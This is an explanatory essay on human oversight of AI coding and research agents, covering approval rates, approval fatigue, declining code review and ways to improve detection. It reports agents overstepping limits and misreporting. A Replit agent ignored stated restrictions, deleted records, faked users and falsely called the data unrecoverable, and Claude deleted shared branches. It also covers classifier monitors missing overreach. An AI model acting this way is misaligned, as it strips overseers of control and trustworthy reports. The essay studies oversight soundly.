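The original authors found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches. They would quite possibly have approved the project if asked at that point.

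The problems came later, when the agent tested its hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on the ambitious hypotheses within hours. For the personas question, it planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration, but it settled on one method after five hours. Anyone who had approved that plan would have approved a different project from the one the agent carried out, which is a problem for developers who treat a plan as a guide to what the agent will do.

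The reviewers' main objections were about judgment:

| Flaw | What the reviewer objected to |
|---|---|
| Poor choice of data | The main personality traits in the personas paper seemed hand-picked |
| Doubtful measurement | One of that paper's measures might be circular |
| Conclusion too broad | The other paper tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work |
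| Little that was new | Parts of the other paper repeated published work |
| Poor writing | Both papers were dense and hard to follow |

The agent ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all of its technical problems by itself. Someone who checked only whether the code ran and the numbers matched would have missed most of what the authors objected to.

The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they knew what a fair test would need, what other researchers had already done, and which weaknesses were fatal. Ordinary conference reviewers have less of this knowledge and often disagree. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

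But noticing the flaws didn't always take months of preparation, since the agent's AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. One pointed out, for example, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing would work. The reviewers listed such points alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. It added caveats when it needed a better experiment. The authors' knowledge therefore seems to have mattered most for deciding which flaws were serious.

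*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar result, that AI reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. The AI reviewers in this study also ended up with only poor papers to judge, so their rejections don't show that they would have recognised a good one.

The human reviewers weren't neutral either. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the projects with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures, but the evidence still comes from only two research questions.

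The study can't show whether these authors caught more errors because they had set the question themselves. No human expert who hadn't worked on the question reviewed the same papers for comparison.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to randomly assign who sets the task, keep the AI the same, and count the errors people catch. Without one, we can't say how much of the difficulty comes from the agent having proposed the work and how much from the work being hard to check.

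Some studies come close. Si and colleagues randomised whether an idea came from a person or an AI, but people carried out the work and the reviewers didn't know whose idea it was. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) studies vibe coding, which means making software by describing to an AI what you want. It varies whether a person or GPT-5 gives the instructions, and whether a person or GPT-5 selects from the results. In one condition GPT-5 instructs and a person selects, which resembles a person reviewing work that an agent has set. But the evaluations it lists are ratings of the results by people and by GPT-5, which don't show how many flaws the person selecting noticed.

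If half the participants in an experiment wrote their own tasks and the other half reviewed an agent's suggestions, the two groups would be reviewing different tasks. If the second group missed more errors, that might be only because the agent's tasks were harder to check.

Researchers could get round this by using the same tasks several times. Suppose they give some developers an hour with a billing system like the gym company's and ask them to write down what needs doing. An agent carries out each task, and the researchers plant an error in some of the results. The developers then review the work on their own tasks, while other developers review exactly the same tasks and results with a different account of where they came from:

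| Group | Who wrote the task | What the reviewer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Own task | The reviewer | "I wrote this" |
| Colleague's task | Someone in the own-task group | "A colleague wrote this" |
| Relabelled task | Someone in the own-task group | "The agent proposed this" |
| Agent's task | The agent | "The agent proposed this" |

If the own-task group caught more errors than the colleague's-task group, setting the task would explain the difference. Any difference between the colleague's-task and relabelled-task groups would come from believing that an AI had proposed the task. If the agent's-task group did worse than the relabelled-task group, the likely cause would be which tasks agents choose or how they describe them. The researchers would have to mislead some participants and tell them so afterwards.

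*From Review to Reuse* (2026), which compares two ways of presenting an agent's work, replays a recorded run so that everyone given the same task sees the agent make the same mistake. This technique would help here too.

Planting mistakes in the code would test only how well people catch execution errors. To study bad goals, the researchers could include a script that looks unused, put a note in a shared folder that lists who needs it, and count how often the script gets deleted in each group. To study omissions, they could add a failing backup outside the code that the agent scans and see who brings it up.

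The experiment would need to be far larger than most of those described here. Suppose people catch 60% of errors in work on their own tasks and 45% in work on other tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 173 judgments of flawed work in each group. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 such judgments for each display. The experiment would need even more if each person made several judgments, because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

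If only 5% of the work were flawed, collecting 173 judgments of flawed work per group would take 3,460 reviews per group. Making about half the material flawed, as both the plan experiment and the final Magentic-UI study did, reduces the number of reviews needed. But rare errors are easier to miss, so such experiments may overestimate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work. A company could avoid this problem by planting a few errors in the work it normally reviews over many months.

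The number of errors caught still wouldn't show whether letting the agent propose tasks was a good idea overall. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) points out that an organisation sees only the result of the arrangement it uses, not how the same task would have gone with the person or the agent alone. The paper proposes redoing some tasks each way, more often where the missing result is hard to predict and less often where redoing the task is expensive. The gym company could occasionally ask a developer to spend a Monday looking for work without the agent's list, then compare what the developer and the agent found.

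## What do people do when they approve agents' work on the job?

Unlike researchers running an experiment, people at work usually don't know which of an agent's answers are wrong, so a company's records can show how often people approve an agent's actions but rarely whether they should have. Interviews add the reasons people give, code repositories show what happened to the work later, and incident reports describe individual failures in detail. None of these sources gives the share of errors that people catch, though some come closer than others.

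### Nearly every command, but not every plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A permission prompt asks whether the agent may take one action, such as running a command. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

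So people don't accept everything they are shown, but this doesn't mean they are good at finding errors in plans. They may reject a plan because of a harmless shortcoming, or just to get another version. In the experiment with GPT-3.5 plans, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones. Claude Code's users had also usually set the goal themselves, so we can't infer much from the 39% about how they would treat a goal that Claude had suggested.

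The 97% approval rate covers only actions that triggered a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. If people mostly exempt routine commands, the actions they are still asked to approve should be riskier than average, which makes the 97% less reassuring.

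Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. But the stakes were equally low throughout, and testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like approval fatigue, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

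Real sessions provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Anthropic re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model did the grading, and people chose their own mode, perhaps partly based on how risky the work was. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in ordinary ones. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

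### Does experience make people careless?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

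People may become less careful as nothing bad happens, or they may stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. Anthropic prefers the second explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise in interruptions is four percentage points, or 80%, so both descriptions are fair.

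Only some interruptions are corrections. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32% of interruptions. They interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, newcomers interrupt to add context or correct something in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%.

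The comparison has other problems. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that the default settings start everyone on manual approval. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user. These users may have preferred to let the agent work on its own from the start.

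The interruption rate, even if accurate, doesn't measure how many problems a user catches. Suppose Claude goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, and an experienced user interrupts nine times. If seven of those interruptions fall on turns that were going wrong, the user catches 70% of the problems, but if only two do, the user catches 20%. A newcomer who interrupts five times and catches three problems does better than an experienced user who interrupts nine times and catches two.

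To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to judge a random sample of turns independently, without knowing whether the user had stepped in, and then follow the same users over time:

| What to measure | If people have grown careless | If people step in when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the agent goes wrong | People interrupt these little more than other turns | People interrupt these far more than other turns |
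| Where people turn on automatic approval | Everywhere, including live systems | Mostly where mistakes are easy to undo |
| Share of errors that the same person stops | Falls with experience | Holds steady or rises |

Partial evidence suggests that developers are being careless when they approve agents' actions without close review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but this concern wasn't associated with more careful approval. The survey can't rule out that people working on safety-critical systems rely on stronger checks later in the process.

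*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to the last row because it follows individual reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. It reports that approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people reviewing pull requests by the agent Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 people reviewing those by Devin. Among reviewers whose rate moved at least five points in either direction, 65% became more approving.

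Reviewers should approve more changes if the agents have improved. The paper favours habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals because reviewers also put less effort into their comments, but better code would need fewer comments too. We can't tell whether reviewers now catch a smaller share of flawed changes without knowing which of the approved changes were flawed.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Trust alone is therefore unlikely to explain every approval, since someone who approves a command to meet a deadline may not trust the agent any more than before.

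### Seventeen developers on how they oversee agents

Usage records can't show what a person looked at before approving an agent's work, so Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, but on separate teams.

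The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight:

| Form of oversight | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Keeping a file of standing instructions; listing things the agent may never delete |
| Joint planning | Drafting a plan with the agent; splitting a task into small pieces; writing the crucial lines of code oneself |
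| Live monitoring | Glancing at the agent's log; noticing that a run is taking unusually long |
| Later review | Reading the changed code; running tests; asking another AI model to judge it |

Participants rarely monitored the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning during that time, and those who did mostly skimmed it. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users give up approvals in order to watch and step in. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants saw little need to watch because they had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. People can also interrupt without watching closely, for instance when they return from a break and find the agent still running. That would fit with the 17% of interruptions that Anthropic attributed to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive.

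Developers put more thought into planning. One had learned from experience that if the plan left technical decisions open, an agent could make one decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Settling such decisions first gave people something to check the result against.

This form of oversight changes most when the agent proposes the task. A team that receives ready-made suggestions can skip the planning, but it then has less information for judging the work in every later check.

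### Shortcuts in later review

Reading an agent's code is slow, and one participant compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. When the agent fixes one fault, it may change something elsewhere, so the developer feels obliged to read everything again. Participants coped by using four shortcuts, each of which works well for some errors and badly for others.

Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what happened in between. Checking only the plan saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan, as the research agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study did when it dropped most of its planned comparison after five hours.

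Another shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer thought that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were good enough. He added that people would have to take full responsibility for the tests and make sure the specification captured what the product's designers wanted. This is hard to do: in the gym company, every test passes after the agent deletes the export script, because nobody wrote a test for what the accountants do each quarter. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

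Developers also skimmed, looking over the names of new functions or reading the agent's explanation to see whether the changes matched it. Skimming can expose an obviously unnecessary function. But if an agent says it is removing an unused script and then removes it, the change matches the explanation even if the removal is a mistake.

Finally, people deferred to the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. A developer who had used the programming language Go for only a month shipped a feature in it and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He had read every line and was probably sincere, but he also said that he was no judge of Go.

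One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But two agents that read the same code can miss the same thing. If nothing in the billing code calls an export script, two agents that read only that code will both find no calls, even if other code runs the script.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is reasonable, since nobody can read everything. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because the researchers didn't check anyone's work. They also can't show how common the habits are, because they covered only 17 people, most of them experienced and from one well-resourced company. But the participants probably know more about what can go wrong than most people who use agents, so it would be surprising if less experienced users were much more thorough.

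### When the volume of code doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company when agents produced far more work. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the shared code) per engineer within a year.

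Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

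| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, but it seems unlikely that they read all the extra ones closely and found nothing to say about any of them.

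Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code more than other code. Allowing for size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Review declined across the whole system, in which AI was by then writing about 90% of the pull requests.

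### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and a slightly smaller share were reverts, which undo earlier changes. A manager might conclude that review was still catching as many errors.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion. It shows how many changes got through review, and a reviewer who stops looking lets everything through. Reverts are more informative because they come later, but a flawed change leads to one only if review misses the flaw, someone notices it afterwards, and the team decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Roughly,

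*revert rate* = *f* × (1 − *d*) × *n* × *u*

where *f* is the share of changes that are flawed and *d* is the detection rate, including whatever automated reviewers catch. Of the flaws that get through, *n* is the share that someone later notices, and *u* is the share of those that the team handles with a revert. Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented numbers show:

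| | Flawed (*f*) | Caught in review (*d*) | Noticed later (*n*) | Reverted (*u*) | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Review weakens and fewer people notice flaws later | 10% | 40% | 33% | 50% | 1% |
| Review weakens but the code improves | 6.7% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1% |

The middle row is plausible because the people who would notice a flaw later are often the same people who used to read the code. The number of missed flaws also depends on how many changes are made. With 21.2 changes a month, the first row gives about 0.8 missed flaws per developer. With 44.3, the middle row gives about 2.7, more than three times as many, at the same revert rate.

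Some errors rarely lead to a revert. If the accountants discover in March that their script is gone, someone will probably write a new one. The company's records would then list the January cleanup as a success and the replacement script as a useful new feature added in spring.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within seven days of merging one, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were simply busier. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

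The researchers take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. The automated reviewers may even have caught problems that people no longer caught. But the data don't include incidents or unfixed defects, so quality could have declined slowly without the data showing it.

### Defects that got through

A later study, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), looked directly for repairs to merged work and found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified fix within 30 days. That is 1.62 times the rate for human ones, which implies a human rate of about 2.8%.

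Agents' changes needed repair more often than people's, though the great majority had no verified fix within a month. The 4.5% is a minimum for flaws that got past review because it counts only those found and fixed in that time, so it would not include the export script. Agents' higher repair rate may partly reflect which jobs people give them.

Information available at the time of merging, such as a change's size and how much review it got, barely distinguished the changes that later needed a fix. The code itself was somewhat more useful. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a model by Rahman and Shihab that uses the changed code to predict whether people will later modify it. Given one change that people later modified and one they didn't, the model would rank them correctly about 67% of the time (a score of 0.671), compared with 50% for guessing. A manager who wants to know which approvals were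 mistakes therefore can't learn much from the approval records and needs someone to read the code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any. People often comment to steer an agent rather than to judge its work, so a count of human comments would overstate how much people check.

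*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person together with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Changes by contributors who owned little of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members, although one would expect newcomers' work to need more checking. Some of the changes without a recorded review may still have been checked, since the person who worked with the AI may have read the code carefully before submitting it, and others may have looked at it without commenting. Many open-source projects also have only one active maintainer, so a second reviewer may not have been available.

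The decline extends beyond AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and other code ended up with about as few as AI-written code. Wordier code would lower this number even if people reviewed it as carefully as before. But that would be an odd explanation for the drop in code without signs of AI use, unless some of that code was also AI-written. This is quite possible, since the study could count only traceable AI use.

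### Approving the task but not the deletion

In a log of its own agents' mistakes, Anthropic describes one that began with a reasonable request, when a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can be on a developer's own computer, on a shared server or both. Claude listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

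The user had approved a reasonable task, tidying up, but the harm came from a deletion that the request didn't mention. A prompt before deleting the branches might have helped, but only if it had made clear that they were shared.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). Prompts usually show the command rather than what it will do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. The reports all describe problems, so they can't show how often approval goes well.

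*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) draws on press coverage to recount a better-known case, in which an investor was building a product with Replit's coding agent. He wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters, and the agent did well enough for eight days. On the ninth, it deleted 1,206 records of executives, created about 4,000 fake users, and falsely told him that the data was unrecoverable.

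Huang argues that the investor authorized the task as a whole, while the agent made its decisions one operation at a time. Each step can look plausible, so someone reading a log full of approvals may not see where the steps were leading. This distinction is useful, but it shouldn't excuse the agent, because the investor had stated his limits and the agent ignored them. More careful approval of the original task wouldn't have changed that.

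An automated reviewer can also misjudge how much a person has agreed to. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the code's shared history.

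Asking for approval of every operation wouldn't solve the gym company's problem with the export script. The operation was exactly what the team had approved when they accepted the suggestion on Monday, and they would have approved it again if a prompt had said "Delete this file?" The user with the old branches needed a better look at the command, but the gym team needed to question the task, which most people have stopped doing by the time a command appears on the screen.

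## Which changes to the review catch more errors?

A company can easily get its reviewers to reject more proposals, but then they will reject more good ones too. It is harder to help them tell flawed proposals from good ones, or notice work the agent never proposed.

Mitchell and colleagues sort the possible changes into six groups. Their position paper collects ideas from earlier research and adds a few new ones, but doesn't test them.

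| Group | Example at the gym company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | The team writes down its own view before reading the agent's | Tested in short experiments |
| Design of the decision | The team picks the best few of eight proposals | One company's report |
| Monitoring of reviewers | A manager plants errors and counts how many the team catches | A known way to measure detection; its effect on agent reviews is untested |
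| Training and exercises | Developers do some of the work without the agent | Proposed for agents |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate | Proposed for agents |
| Roles and incentives | Someone who gains nothing from approval makes the decision | Proposed for agents |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it. If they have to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, they may notice when the two conflict. This mainly helps with errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong answer.

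Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea along with two others. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, after a 30-second wait, or when they asked for it.

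| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a choice, wait or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the three designs in the last column, people caught more of the AI's errors but weren't more accurate overall, so they must have made less use of its good advice. Judging from the averages, they were correct about 67% of the time when the AI was right, down from 72%. Catching more errors would be worth that loss for deletions, where a wrong approval can do lasting harm, but not for error messages.

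The three designs also didn't differ significantly from each other. The results are evidence that making people stop and think helps, but not that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Designs that made people think had an average preference rating of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the others, a small difference that could be due to chance. Still, a company that chooses its review tool by asking users which they like could end up with the one that catches fewer errors.

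Committing first can also make people less willing to change their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which participants (27 in total) disagreed with the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after controlling for who was right. Reviewers who hold to their first answer are less likely to accept an agent's errors, but they are also less likely to correct their own.

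One way round this is to hide the AI's answer from people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. In simulations using ten existing sets of judgments, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice.

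But the procedure was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure gained about 10 points. At these rates, it would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, even though it would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The reason is how each method settles disagreements. When the AI contradicted a person's correct answer, that person kept it 80% of the time. In the simulated procedure, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

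A team that mainly wants to avoid harmful approvals could investigate disagreements instead of putting them to a vote. If a developer wants to keep the export script and the agent proposes deleting it, someone would phone the accountants. This could add a lot of work, since the second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data.

When the agent proposes tasks, deciding first can mean writing a separate task list, which also helps with errors of omission. Besides adding tasks that the agent missed, a second list gives a rough idea of how many tasks are on neither list:

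total needed tasks ≈ (needed tasks on the agent's list × needed tasks on the team's list) ÷ needed tasks on both

Suppose the agent lists six needed tasks, the team lists five, and three appear on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 tasks. The two lists contain eight different tasks, so about two are probably missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Like the earlier coverage calculation, it assumes that the lists are independent, so the estimate will be too low if the team and the agent tend to find the same tasks. Using it on an agent's task list is only a proposal.

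### Making people give a reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the effect of requiring written reasons with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, a language model. Four were deliberately flawed. They cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit the document. About half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The rest also had to write a short reason for every decision.

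| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who gave reasons rejected many more flawed suggestions without rejecting any more of the sound ones. Their sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory, rose from roughly 0.5 to 1.3, so they had become better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just stricter. This is the most encouraging result among these remedies.

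Asking for a separate decision on each suggestion seems to have done little by itself. In a third group, students could accept everything at once, and 32% did so. That is almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight suggestions one at a time. All the students saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes.

The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or repeated the AI's stated benefits. Many who rejected them called the change unnecessary without explaining why. Students were better at identifying faulty logic than at saying why a suggestion didn't suit their project. The proposal to delete the export script also doesn't suit its project, though its logic is fine as far as the code goes.

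The exercise may have helped mainly by slowing people down, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of explaining a decision. Either way, written reasons don't prove that a company's reviewers were careful. The students did the exercise only once. Reviewers who have to give reasons every week might start pasting in the same sentence, as some students did within a single list.

Giving reasons took a modest amount of extra time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons spent a median of about five minutes on a list with four flawed suggestions, compared with two for the others. Students who gave reasons caught about one more of the four on average.

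Flaws would usually be rarer at work. If 5% of suggestions were flawed and the effect stayed the same, a team would catch about one extra flaw in every ten lists of eight suggestions, and doing so would take about half an hour. Preventing the deletion of something the accountants need is worth half an hour, but that is a long time to spend keeping an error message from becoming slightly less clear. The team could ask for reasons only when a suggestion would be hard to undo.

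More specific questions have produced less convincing results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

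People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. They did significantly better than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly better than the control group. But the paper's regression, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups in the opposite order and also reverses the difference between flawed and sound plans. Someone may have swapped the labels for right and wrong answers. Until that is resolved, the study is weak evidence for either question.

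People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, but they found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone and did no better with it. This is a reason not to add every available prompt to a review screen.

A language model also wrote the assumptions that people chose from. For the export script, the useful assumption is that nobody outside the codebase runs it, but a model that had overlooked the accountants might leave it out. A question such as "Who could this affect, and have you asked them?" doesn't depend on the agent having identified the answer.

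### Picking a few proposals from many

If an agent produces more proposals than anyone needs, the reviewer has to choose among them. Rejecting proposals then becomes a normal part of the job, and a proposal has to be better than the others, not just acceptable.

WorkOS's *Curating queues beats approving actions* (2026) describes how this works at one software company. An agent that writes posts for the company's blog also proposes the topics, eight at a time, each with a title, an angle and the event that prompted it. An employee reviews the queue when convenient, keeps the topics worth writing about and drops the rest. The agent doesn't have to wait for this review.

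WorkOS recommends watching for two signs of trouble:

- **Near-total acceptance.** If the reviewer keeps almost everything, the choice has become a formality.
- **A growing backlog.** If the agent adds proposals faster than people can review them, old ones pile up and go out of date. WorkOS suggests tracking the age of the oldest item and having the agent produce fewer.

A high acceptance rate is more informative here than it was for the gym team's list, because an agent that deliberately proposes more tasks than needed should give the reviewer plenty to reject. But a reviewer could lower the rate by rejecting proposals at random.

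The queue also records what people turned down, so the team can see which themes the agent keeps proposing and which ones people keep rejecting. But WorkOS reports no acceptance rate or measure of the posts' quality, so its account is evidence that the arrangement is practical, not that it catches more errors.

Choosing helps only as much as the reviewer's judgment does. Suppose someone scores *n* proposals and picks the highest. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, the average gain over picking at random is

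*r* × *m*

where *r* is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and true quality, and *m* is how far the highest of *n* scores lies above the average, in standard deviations. For eight proposals, *m* is about 1.42. A reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 would gain about 0.7 standard deviations, a substantial improvement. With the 0.16 that experts managed for human research ideas in Si and colleagues' study, the gain would be 0.23. For AI ideas the correlation was slightly negative, so choosing the highest-scoring idea wouldn't have helped at all.

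Several proposals can also share one mistake. The AI in the meal experiment always offered four replacements, but when it chose the wrong ingredient to remove, all four were replacements for that ingredient. Likewise, eight ideas for tidying the billing code wouldn't include fixing the backup. The meal experiment didn't compare a choice of four with a single suggestion, so it can't show whether having a choice helped.

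WorkOS itself warns that a queue can't replace permission checks. Choosing a blog topic is harmless until someone publishes the post, and the company requires separate approval to publish it. If someone edits the draft after asking for approval, they have to ask again. WorkOS also says people should approve actions such as sending money, deleting records or changing live software. The gym team could safely choose its cleanup tasks from a list but would still want a separate check before the agent deleted anything.

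### Planting known errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Because the airport knows how many threats it inserted, it can calculate the share that the screener caught. It can't calculate this for real threats because nobody knows how many went undetected.

A company can test reviewers in the same way. It might add a suggestion to delete a file that the monthly report needs, then automatically block the deletion if the team approves it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a company could respond to a missed error with a break for the reviewer, a change of reviewer or more training.

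Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewer might be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to half of them.

The number of planted errors needed for a more precise estimate is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) ÷ *m*²

where *d* is the expected detection rate and *m* is the acceptable margin of error. If *d* is 0.7:

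| Margin of error | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 21 |
| 10 percentage points | 81 |
| 5 percentage points | 323 |

The gym team would need about 81 planted errors to measure its detection rate to within 10 percentage points, which would take more than a year and a half at one error per weekly list. The software company that doubled its output per developer averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect 81 planted errors in just over a month by adding them to 1% of its reviews. To compare individual reviewers fairly, it would still need about 81 planted errors for each reviewer.

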